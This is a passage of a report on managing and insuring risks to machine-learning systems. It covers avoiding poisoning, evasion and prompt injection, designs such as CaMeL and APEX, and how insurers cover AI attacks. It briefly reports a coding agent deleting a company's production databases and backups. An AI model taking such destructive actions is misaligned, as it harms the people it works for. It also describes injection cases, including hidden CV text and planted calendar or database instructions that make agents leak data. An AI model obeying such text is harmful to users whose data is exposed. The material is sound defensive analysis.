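An organisation can avoid every attack on a machine-learning system by not using one, but it then loses the system's benefits. It can also limit machine learning to tasks where errors do little harm, or keep the system and remove one exposure, such as a source of training data that outsiders can edit. The best measurements of avoidance are for prompt injection, where designs that stop a language model from acting on text from outsiders have reduced successful attacks to about 1% or less in several tests. These designs usually also make the model fail at some ordinary tasks. The evidence that avoidance works against poisoning is mostly reasoning rather than measurement.

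Removing one exposure can look much like mitigation, but one workable test is whether the attacker's route still exists. If a bank's fraud detector stops reading the free-text message attached to a payment, a fraudster gains nothing by changing the message, so the bank has avoided that route. If the bank keeps the message and screens it for suspicious wording, the route remains but an attack is less likely to succeed, which is mitigation. In both cases, the fraudster can still vary the amount and timing of payments, so dropping the message lowers the overall risk of evasion but doesn't eliminate it.

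### Doing without machine learning

For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine people from different UK financial firms between June and August 2023. Four worked in asset management, and the others worked in wealth management, investment banking, financial planning, financial advice and at a hedge fund. They included developers, managers and a chief executive, but nobody from a risk team.

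One asset manager in McGee's interviews had decided against AI altogether. It probably gave up little, because its existing models were transparent and worked well. McGee didn't compare its losses with those of the other firms, so we can't tell from the interviews whether avoiding AI left the firm better off.

Switching off a detector is harder to justify when it works much better than the alternative. Suppose fraudsters try to steal $10 million a year from a bank, the detector stops $9 million of it, and fixed rules would stop $6 million. Replacing the detector with fixed rules would cost the bank $3 million a year, far more than the $20,000 a year that the bank in the earlier example expected to lose to poisoning. The switch would make sense only if attacks were much more likely or costly than in that example, or if a single attack could ruin the bank.

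The fixed rules or human reviewers that replace a machine-learning system also have weaknesses, since fraudsters can work around rules and reviewers get tired. A fair comparison would measure how often the rules or reviewers fail, but this baseline is hard to establish because people and AI systems perform the same task in different ways.

A less drastic option is to use a narrower kind of machine learning. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, argues that a specialised system might be safer than a large language model, which engineers are tempted to use for everything because it is easy to use and good at many tasks. For example, a bank could sort customers' emails with a classifier that can only output the name of a department. Hidden instructions in an email could then at worst send it to the wrong department. The classifier would still be vulnerable to poisoning and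 evasion.

### Using it only where errors do little harm

The other eight firms in McGee's study used AI, for instance to predict markets, automate back-office work and summarise calls. All were reluctant to let it act or send output to clients without human oversight, though one listed automated financial advice among its uses. Most introduced AI gradually and in low-risk cases. Their reasons for caution included opaque models, regulation and reputation, so the interviews provide little evidence of how firms respond to poisoning or evasion in particular.

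Human oversight only mitigates the risk, because the model still contributes to the decision. Four interviewees pointed out that people can be fooled by convincing but wrong output, which is what an attacker would try to produce. Avoiding the risk means taking any decision that could cause harm away from the model.

A low-stakes use can also become high-stakes without any change to the model. Suppose a bank uses a model only to decide which payments its staff should check first. If the bank later approves the lowest-ranked payments automatically, a fraudster who fools the ranking gets the money. The bank should reassess the risk whenever someone connects the model's output to another system.

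### Deciding whether to deploy or withdraw

Under NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), an organisation makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead with a system before building it. A stage called "map" should give it enough information for this decision by establishing the system's purpose, its likely benefits and costs, whom it could affect, and the risks of any bought-in components. If the organisation goes ahead, it measures the risks and then decides whether the system achieves its purpose and should be deployed. *Manage*, a chapter of NIST's online playbook for the framework, also recommends considering workable non-AI alternatives.

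Under the framework, an organisation should also safely stop developing and using a system if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. It should resume only when it can manage the risks. The playbook adds more ordinary reasons to stop, such as a risk that exceeds the organisation's tolerance or that the organisation lacks the capacity to mitigate.

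A bank could decide in advance to switch off its detector if an audit finds attacks in more than one in 1,000 approved payments. It would need fixed rules ready to take over and would have to test them regularly, because rules unused for three years may no longer work. The playbook also recommends preserving evidence for investigators and setting criteria for switching a system back on.

NIST doesn't specify how much risk is too much, and in 2023 it described evaluating the framework's effectiveness as future work. The procedure seems sensible, but the framework contains no evidence that it helps organisations make better decisions.

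### Keeping attackers out of the training data

NIST's playbook recommends tracking third-party data and models and withdrawing those that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, but it doesn't estimate how much poisoning this would prevent.

A bank that trains its fraud detector only on its own records avoids the risk that someone will poison outside data by buying an expired domain or editing Wikipedia. However, its records still include payments made by fraudsters, and a dishonest employee could change them. The bank can measure the cost of refusing outside data by training the detector with and without it. If outside data would raise the share of fraud the bank stops from 90% to 92%, refusing it would cost $200,000 a year on $10 million of attempted fraud.

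A chatbot that doesn't learn from live input can't pick up abuse from its users the way Microsoft's Tay did. But a model that stays fixed gets out of date. A bank's fraud detector that never learns from new cases will miss new kinds of fraud, even if nobody attacks it. If the bank instead collects new records for a month and checks them before retraining, it reduces the risk but doesn't avoid it, because a poisoned record that passes the checks still gets into the training data.

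An organisation can freeze a dataset by saving one copy and training only on that copy, so that later changes to the source have no effect. It has to save the contents, because the images at a fixed list of web addresses can still change. Freezing also preserves any poison already in the data, and the data becomes outdated.

None of these measures protects an organisation that starts with someone else's model. The model may already have a backdoor, and further training on clean data may not remove it. NIST's playbook warns that poor documentation of pretrained models makes it harder to anticipate failures and trace their causes. A bank can train its own fraud detector from scratch, but few organisations can afford to do that for a capable language model, and those that can usually need text from the web. An organisation that refuses both web data and other people's models therefore usually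 has to do without a language model.

### Keeping attackers out of the input

Evasion requires an attacker to control some of the model's input. A car could take speed limits from a digitally signed map instead of a camera, so a sticker on a road sign would have no effect. The car would then miss temporary limits at roadworks and depend on the map's supplier. If it used both sources and followed the lower limit, a sticker could still slow the car down but could not make it exceed the mapped limit.

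If the antivirus product Cylance had ignored the harmless-looking text that researchers added to malware, the trick would have failed, but the product would have lost information that helped it recognise ordinary files. Removing a feature makes most sense when attackers can change it easily and the model is almost as accurate without it. An organisation can test the second condition by retraining the model without the feature and comparing the two models' accuracy on clean data.

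### Limiting what injected text can do

An attacker can steal information through an AI assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send information out. An assistant that reads a mailbox and sends email meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, whereas filters and training against prompt injection only make it less likely. A company could stop the assistant from sending anything outside the company, let it read only text from trusted sources, or give it no private data.

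Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that even a link in an assistant's answer can leak data. If the link's address contained a customer's account number, for example, the attacker would receive that number when the user clicked the link.

Other kinds of harm don't need all three conditions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The attack works without any private data or outgoing message.

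Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore propose more broadly that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. David C recommends a similar rule that came out of an online discussion. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more access to the company's systems than the stranger has.

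Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply their principle.

| Design | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Injected text in the results can't reach the model, but the model can't use the results either. |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text. | An attacker can change the content of an action, such as the body of an email. |
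| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | An attacker can get a document misclassified. |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text. Another reads the text but has no tools. | An attacker can make the reading model return false information. |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the outside text. | An attacker can change the data that the program handles. |
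| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer. | A malicious user can still influence the first step, such as a database query. |

They support these designs with reasoning and ten case studies, including an email assistant and a software engineering agent. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so an organisation that wants a guarantee has to decide which tasks its agent won't perform.

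### How CaMeL works and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a "code, then execute" design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on it.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the task.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs information from outside text, a second model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result with a tag that determines how the program may use it.
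4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. The program reads the calendar, formats the entries and sends them to the boss's address. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to email the contact list to a stranger, the instruction never reaches the planning model, and the program has no step that would carry it out. The entry could still make the emailed schedule wrong.

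Two teams with competing designs measured CaMeL's performance. *APEX* (2026) used one fairly capable model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small. Both teams ran AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. *APEX* also used part of a second benchmark, ASB, which places attackers' tools among the agent's ordinary ones.

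| Test | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, *APEX* | 88.7% | 76.3% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, Xu and colleagues | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| ASB, *APEX* | 88.2% | 88.2% | 59.8% | 13.8% |

With CaMeL, the more capable model completed about 12 fewer of every 100 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The smaller models failed at more than half of the tasks they could do without it, largely because they struggled to write working programs. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts. Repeated repairs also raised average use from 28,000 to 93,700 tokens per task, which would more than triple the bill for an organisation that pays by the token.

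In tests by Xu and colleagues, only 20 of 13,935 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and 17 of those were against a single model. Security was much weaker on ASB, and on a subset of that benchmark an adaptive attack raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.8% to 26.3%. CaMeL's planning model treats the descriptions of its tools as trusted, which may explain its weakness to tools supplied by attackers. An organisation that uses CaMeL should therefore check who supplies the tools.

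### Newer designs

In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model commits to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text. The model doesn't write the security rules. Software allows an action only if the user's request contains the exact recipient, amount or other value that determines what the action affects. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. If an account number appears only in the invoice the user wants paid, CapLite has to ask the user to confirm it. It also doesn't control the wording of messages.

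*APEX* did better on ordinary tasks. It turns the user's request into a contract that states which actions the agent may take and where the details of those actions may come from, then checks each action against the contract. It also plants decoy values in outside text to reveal when the agent uses information it shouldn't. On AgentDojo it completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks, about two percentage points fewer than the undefended agent, and no attack succeeded. Across six benchmarks, the highest attack success rate was 0.56%. However, an AI agent makes some of the judgements, so the protection depends partly on that agent being right. *APEX* also can't fully handle requests such as "do the tasks in this email", where the user deliberately lets outside text decide what happens.

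Connecting agents brings back a risk that each avoids alone. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies on the use of data. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A malicious instruction in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

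In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to zero when Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass outside data separately from instructions. This separation made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because they normally choose each step after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the system completed 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 57% of the tasks, but in real use someone would have to recognise which attempt had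 succeeded.

Injected text couldn't add steps to these plans, but an attacker could influence which branch the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They also altered an advertisement's pixels so that the model reading the screen chose the wrong place to click. The design blocked prompt injection but left the system open to evasion, which neither of the extra checks they tried reliably stopped.

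### Uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk

David C argues that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely, because a language model processes instructions and data as one stream of tokens. By contrast, he says, developers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, because a database can keep commands and data apart. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

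His advice also suggests a way to judge the remaining risk. An organisation should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and ask what the worst outcome would be. If an assistant only drafts replies for staff to review, that may be an embarrassing draft, but if it can make payments, the attacker could empty an account.

A bank could require a person to approve each payment, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The bank could set a firmer limit with software that lets the assistant pay only accounts the customer has paid before, up to $500 a day. If even a loss of that size is unacceptable, the bank can give the assistant no access to payments and have customers make them in its ordinary app. Customers would lose some convenience, but text hidden in an email could no longer make the assistant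 move their money.

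## Can the risk be transferred to someone else?

An organisation can pass on part of the cost of an attack on its machine-learning system by buying insurance or getting a supplier to agree to pay. It still has to deal with the attack and meet its legal duties to anyone harmed. Insurers advertise cover for both poisoning and evasion, but they have published almost no information about the claims they pay. There is also no evidence that insurance makes either attack less common.

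### What insurance leaves with the buyer

Insurers mostly divide their policies by the kind of harm, not by the technology that caused it. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computers. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers a client's financial losses from bad advice or faulty work, and general liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb says it expects many AI incidents to lead to familiar claims, such as fraud or negligent advice.

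These policies leave some losses uncovered. *Insuring the AI Age* (2025), a guide from the insurance broker WTW, gives two examples. Cyber insurance covers a data breach caused by AI but leaves a gap if the stolen data is the company's own confidential information. General liability insurance doesn't cover AI advice that causes only financial harm, so the company would also need E&O cover. A bank whose fraud detector approves a criminal's payment may need crime insurance as well.

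Even a policy that covers a loss rarely pays for all of it. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies adopting AI, with an insurer that pays a fixed share of losses above a deductible, up to a limit. Suppose a bank's policy pays 80% of any loss above $50,000, to a maximum of $1 million. If poisoning costs the bank $400,000, the insurer pays $280,000 and the bank bears $120,000. If it costs $2 million, the insurer pays the $1 million maximum and the bank bears the rest. The bank also has to repair the model and win back any customers who left.

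Policies written specifically for AI have limits of up to $50 million. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much, and describe the policies as expensive and often narrow. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the market's growth, though the paper's description of current policies is unflattering.

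### Indemnities, guarantees and outsourcing

An **indemnity** is a supplier's promise to pay for certain losses that its customer suffers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity with no limit on the amount can still cover only particular causes of loss. The indemnities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud offer business customers mainly concern claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. A bank whose assistant obeys instructions hidden in a web page would probably recover nothing under such an indemnity.

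An indemnity is also worth only as much as the supplier can pay. Suppose a small company supplies the same fraud detector to 50 banks, and a poisoned update costs each bank $400,000. The company would owe the banks $20 million, but if it has only $2 million, each bank would recover just $40,000. The banks can require the supplier to buy insurance, but they should check whether all 50 would share one policy limit.

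Under a **performance guarantee**, a supplier promises that its model will reach a set standard and pays its customers if it doesn't. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has backed such guarantees since 2018 under the name aiSure. The protection against attacks depends on what the guarantee measures. Suppose a supplier guarantees a bank that its fraud detector will classify 95% of payments correctly, and the detector's accuracy is normally 96%. Poisoning that reduces accuracy to 90% would trigger a payout. A backdoor that lets through 200 fraudulent payments in a million would lower accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, so the bank would receive nothing even if those payments were worth $2 million. A guarantee based on money lost to fraud would suit the bank better.

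**Outsourcing** moves the work to another company but doesn't necessarily move the losses. If a bank pays a specialist to run its fraud detector, customers whose money disappears will still complain to the bank, and the contract determines whether the specialist reimburses the bank. The specialist may be better at stopping attacks, but the bank can no longer inspect the training records itself, and a specialist that serves 50 banks with one model gives attackers a single target.

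### Are poisoning and evasion insurable?

Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The table applies a shorter version, with six conditions, to evasion and two kinds of poisoning.

| Condition | Evasion | Poisoning of one company's data | Poisoning of a model many companies share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is random from the buyer's point of view | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
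| Insurers can assess its likelihood and size | Poorly, because attackers adapt and claims are scarce | Poorly, because a backdoor can stay hidden | Very poorly |
| Buyers' losses are independent of one another | Usually, unless they use the same model | Usually | No |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Yes, with a policy limit | Yes, with a policy limit | Yes for each policy, but the total can be enormous |
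| The premium is affordable | Probably, for limited cover | Probably, for limited cover | Probably not |
| The buyer doesn't cause the loss intentionally | Yes | Usually, though a dishonest employee complicates matters | Yes |

The last condition still allows insurance against attacks. Insurers cover burglary, which is also intentional, because the householder doesn't commit it. An organisation that knowingly leaves its training data open to editing has a weaker claim, since the insurer may argue that the loss was hardly a matter of chance.

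Poisoning is harder to assess than evasion because of the delay before anyone notices it, whereas a fraudulent payment that evades the detector has a specific date. If an attacker poisons a bank's records in March, and the bank changes insurers in July and discovers the problem in September, the two insurers may disagree about whose policy applies.

Independent losses make an insurer's total payout predictable. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is less than 0.2%. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that someone has poisoned it badly enough to cost each of them $1 million. The expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer will owe either nothing or $1 billion.

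This is a realistic concern because three providers account for more than 80% of business use of the large models on which companies build their own systems. Trout and colleagues think such correlated losses are low or manageable now but expect them to grow quickly. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of these underlying models for now. A company insured against the poisoning of its own data could therefore have no cover for a backdoor already in the model it downloaded.

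Insurers could also spread these larger losses by forming a pool that pays for a disaster jointly, or by selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event happens. A bond needs a trigger that everyone can verify, and there is no accepted trigger for AI. A provider's outage, for example, is easy to confirm but may not reflect how much its customers lost. Governments could also pay for losses above a very large amount, as they have done for terrorism.

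Some doubt that AI risk is insurable even without a shared disaster. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that generative AI fails three of Berliner's nine original criteria and strains five more. CSIS considers the most basic problem to be that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls customers claim to have are in place. These judgements concern a whole technology, and an insurer can avoid some of the difficulty by covering one named attack on one system it has examined, with a low limit.

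### What insurers publicly claim to cover

The most detailed comparison so far of AI threats with insurance appeared in May 2026. It lists 55 threats, mostly from security catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS, and 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using a language model to help review the sources, and then settled their disagreements as a group.

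| Public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear, so might cover it | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Irrelevant, or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Providers claim to cover evasion and data poisoning unusually often. They publicly describe nine products as covering evasion, a total that only intellectual-property infringement matches, and eight as covering poisoning. Products from Armilla, AIUC, Munich Re, Testudo, Coalition and Axa XL are described as covering both. The researchers placed both attacks in their most insurable group.

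These counts are upper bounds. The researchers coded marketing material, regulatory filings and press reports, and did not examine signed contracts or paid claims. They counted a product as covering a threat if its public description was broad enough to include that threat, even if the policy's conditions might defeat most claims. They expected the number to fall substantially if someone repeated the exercise with real policies. The category for evasion also includes getting past the identity checks that banks run on new customers, so an insurer that meant to cover only fake identity documents could count towards the nine.

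Attackers can steal information through an AI assistant that combines private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel. No insurance product clearly covers or excludes this combination. The researchers advise organisations to remove one of the three before relying on insurance, because the weakness comes from how the system is set up and is not really a matter of chance.

In June 2026, a companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found little relation between how many products cover a threat and how often the threat occurs. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Wide insurance cover for poisoning or evasion is therefore poor evidence that these attacks are common.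 Counts of public incidents are also biased, because companies have good reason not to disclose some attacks, such as a backdoor in a bank's fraud detector.

### Exclusions since January 2026

Some insurers were adding cover for AI while others were removing it. In January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office took effect in many US states, allowing insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. By July 2026, US regulators had approved more than 80% of such exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues.

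These exclusions vary in scope. The standard wording applies to systems trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This clearly includes an assistant that writes emails. It probably doesn't include a model that classifies road signs, though an insurer might argue that a classification is a "response". W. R. Berkley's proposed wording, quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, is much broader. It would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including a fraud detector. In the May comparison, one of the company's exclusions applied to 39 of the 55 threats.

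An approved form allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. A company can find out whether its own policies contain an exclusion only by reading them at each renewal. An exclusion can at least make clear what a policy doesn't cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from older policies that don't mention AI. A company that relies on one of these may not learn whether it is insured until it makes a claim.

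### Setting a premium without past claims

Insurers normally base premiums on years of claims data, which they don't have for attacks on machine-learning systems. Records from related fields can help them estimate the size of losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its scenarios for AI agents with documented losses ranging from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. It doesn't use those records to estimate how often AI agents will cause losses, which is harder than estimating the size of the losses.

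Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, propose a formula that takes account of rare, very large losses:

premium = (1 + μ) × E[C] + r × (CVaR[C] − E[C]).

C is the total the insurer pays out in a year, and E[C] is its average. The loading μ covers administration and profit. CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average payout in the worst years, such as the worst 5%. The insurer has to hold capital for those years, and r is the annual cost of each dollar held. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use μ = 0.15 and r = 0.06.

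Suppose a bank wants full cover either for a one-in-twenty chance of losing $400,000 or for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 million.

| | 1-in-20 chance of $400,000 | 1-in-1,000 chance of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Average in the worst 5% of years | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Premium based on the worst 5% | $45,800 | $45,800 |
| Average in the worst 1% of years | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
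| Premium based on the worst 1% | $45,800 | $141,800 |

Both premiums are more than twice the average payout, because the insurer charges for the capital it must hold. The table also shows that the premium depends heavily on how the insurer defines a bad year. If the insurer looks at the worst 5% of years, the two risks appear identical, because the $20 million loss happens in only one in fifty of those years. If it looks at the worst 1%, the rarer loss costs three times as much to insure.

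Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki applied the formula to AI that looks for breast cancer in mammograms, with limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. The premium was 24% above the average payout for routine screening and 20% above it for women with symptoms or suspicious results. A buyer therefore gets back less than it pays on average, but it can hold less capital of its own against a bad year.

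The insurer would also require a particular decision threshold, the score above which the software flags a mammogram. In routine screening, the threshold that maximised accuracy had 77% more risk of very large losses than the one the insurer would require. But the required threshold flagged 15.9% of women, compared with 0.8% under the threshold that minimised average losses. Each false alarm costs money to investigate, so a provider using the threshold with the lowest average losses would be worse off under the contract. Similarly, a bank whose insurer required a stricter fraud detector would have to review many more honest payments.

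This method works better for ordinary errors than for attacks. A hospital can measure how often its software misses a cancer and expect a similar rate next year, but a fraudster searches for payments that score just below whatever threshold the bank uses. The formula works for attacks only if the insurer can estimate how attackers will behave.

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed basing premiums on tests of the insured system instead of waiting for claims. Their formula is

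premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers would estimate it from similar incidents that didn't involve AI and from red teaming, in which testers attack the system to see how much damage they can do. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, which insurers would estimate from tests under realistic conditions. Exposure is the amount of use. The remaining factors adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, the industry, and the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once.

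Suppose an incident would cost the bank $400,000 and has a probability of 0.005 per million payments. If the bank handles ten million payments a year, its expected annual loss is $20,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.3 for working in finance and 1.2 for sharing a supplier with other customers, which gives $28,080. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $28,080 / 0.9, or $31,200. These multipliers are invented, and Trout and colleagues don't provide real ones.

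A price based on tests can change as soon as the system does, and it can be lower for a customer who uses a specific defence. Trout and colleagues suggest charging customers less if they use designs such as CaMeL, which keeps outside text from controlling an assistant's actions, than if they use filters that a creative attacker can get past.

The probability is the weakest input for poisoning and evasion. Trout and colleagues would estimate it with non-adversarial tests, which measure how often a system fails in normal use. Red teaming shows how much harm an attacker could do, but not how many attackers will try. A detector that testers fool in nine attempts out of ten might face a thousand attacks next year or none. For now, an insurer would have to estimate the number of attacks from judgement or records of similar crimes.

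The tests also require cooperation that may be hard to get. According to *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an opinion article from Insurance Thought Leadership, customers worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute, and insurers worry about being sued if they discover a weakness and don't act on it.

### Disputes over claims

Cyber insurers usually treat AI incidents as unauthorised access, which doesn't describe many attacks on machine-learning systems well. An intruder who breaks into a bank's database and changes the labels on its training records has clearly gained unauthorised access, but a fraud ring can poison the same records by making real payments from its own accounts, as any customer is allowed to do. Evasion is similar, because the attacker only submits an input to a system built to receive inputs.

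A separate AI policy might not solve the problem. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) defines liability risks as failures "without any adversarial tampering". If an AI policy followed that definition, a bank's cyber insurer could refuse to pay because nobody broke in, while its AI insurer could refuse because the failure was caused by an attack. Some newer AI policies appear to treat attacks as performance failures, which would help. The bank can reduce this risk by having both insurers state in writing which of them covers poisoning and evasion.

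Prompt injection may be easier to claim for under a cyber policy, because it often ends in stolen data or misused accounts, but the cause may still be hard to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. No attacker was involved, but a hidden instruction could have caused the same damage, and the company might then have had to claim under a different policy.

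To establish a claim, a company needs to reconstruct what happened. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) identifies three things that companies currently can't reliably show together: that the system had enforceable limits on what it could do, that surviving records show what it did and why, and that the resulting loss matches insurance the company holds. For an evasion claim, the bank would need the original input and the model's score. For a poisoning claim, it would need old versions of the training data and a record of who changed them. Prompt injection can be especially hard to prove because the attacker may have edited or deleted the web page that contained the instruction.

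An exclusion for failures of the underlying model makes this harder still. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the original model and checking the data the company added to decide whether a backdoor came from the model's provider or from the company's own training. This works only if the company kept that data and can still use the same version of the original model.

Insurers and customers can also disagree about how many losses there were. Suppose a fraud ring uses one backdoor to steal $2,000 from a bank 300 times, and the bank's policy covers everything above a $50,000 deductible per loss. The insurer pays $550,000 if the thefts count as one loss of $600,000, but nothing if they count as 300 losses, because each is below the deductible. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin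 Towers was one event or two. A policy could avoid this dispute by stating that all thefts that use the same backdoor count as one loss.

### Legal duties that remain

A contract between a company and its supplier settles which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't remove an injured person's claim. If a car misreads an altered stop sign and hits someone, the victim can seek compensation from the carmaker, whatever the supplier of the vision system has promised. The carmaker can then try to recover the money from the supplier, but the carmaker bears the loss if the supplier is bankrupt or the indemnity excludes attacks.

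The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this liability further by applying no-fault liability to software and AI systems, as Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki note. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Under no-fault liability, the victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A company can't exclude this liability to an injured person by contract. The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, not purely financial losses, so it matters more to a carmaker than to a bank whose customers lose money.

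Companies that supply AI products in Europe may therefore want more insurance. The directive could also make insurance more expensive, since insurers would have to pay claims that victims might previously have lost because they could not prove carelessness.

### Does insurance reduce attacks?

Insurance can make an organisation less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A bank that recovers most of its fraud losses has less reason to pay for a better detector. Insurers counter this by setting deductibles, requiring certain controls, and charging careful customers less. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

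These measures can sometimes leave an organisation more careful than it would have been without insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), this depends partly on whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause. A company with $5 million has little financial reason to prevent a $100 million disaster, since it can lose only what it has. An insurer that would owe much more has a stronger reason to demand precautions. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner gains only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains most of it.

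Insurance can also affect attackers, because criminals who know that an insurer will cover a ransom may expect victims to pay more readily. This seems less important for evasion, where a fraudster profits from the approved payment whether or not the bank is insured. It could matter if someone planted a backdoor and demanded money to reveal it.

The available measurements come from ordinary cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of US cyber insurers consistently pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole, and that the gap between the best and worst insurers widened during the 2020 ransomware surge. They attribute part of this to customers' better security. An insurer can also lower the share it pays out by charging more or turning away risky customers, neither of which prevents an attack.

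A survey of German businesses gives somewhat better evidence. Cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy insurance may already take security more seriously, so the difference doesn't show that insurance caused the smaller rise. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. Tomei and colleagues are more optimistic, but they argue from incentives and don't measure the effect.

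None of these measurements concerns attacks on machine-learning systems. To find out whether insurance reduces poisoning or evasion, researchers would need to look for attacks in the same way at similar organisations with and without insurance. Counting claims would not be enough, because uninsured organisations make none, even when attacks succeed.

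## When do organisations keep the risk, and can keeping it pay?

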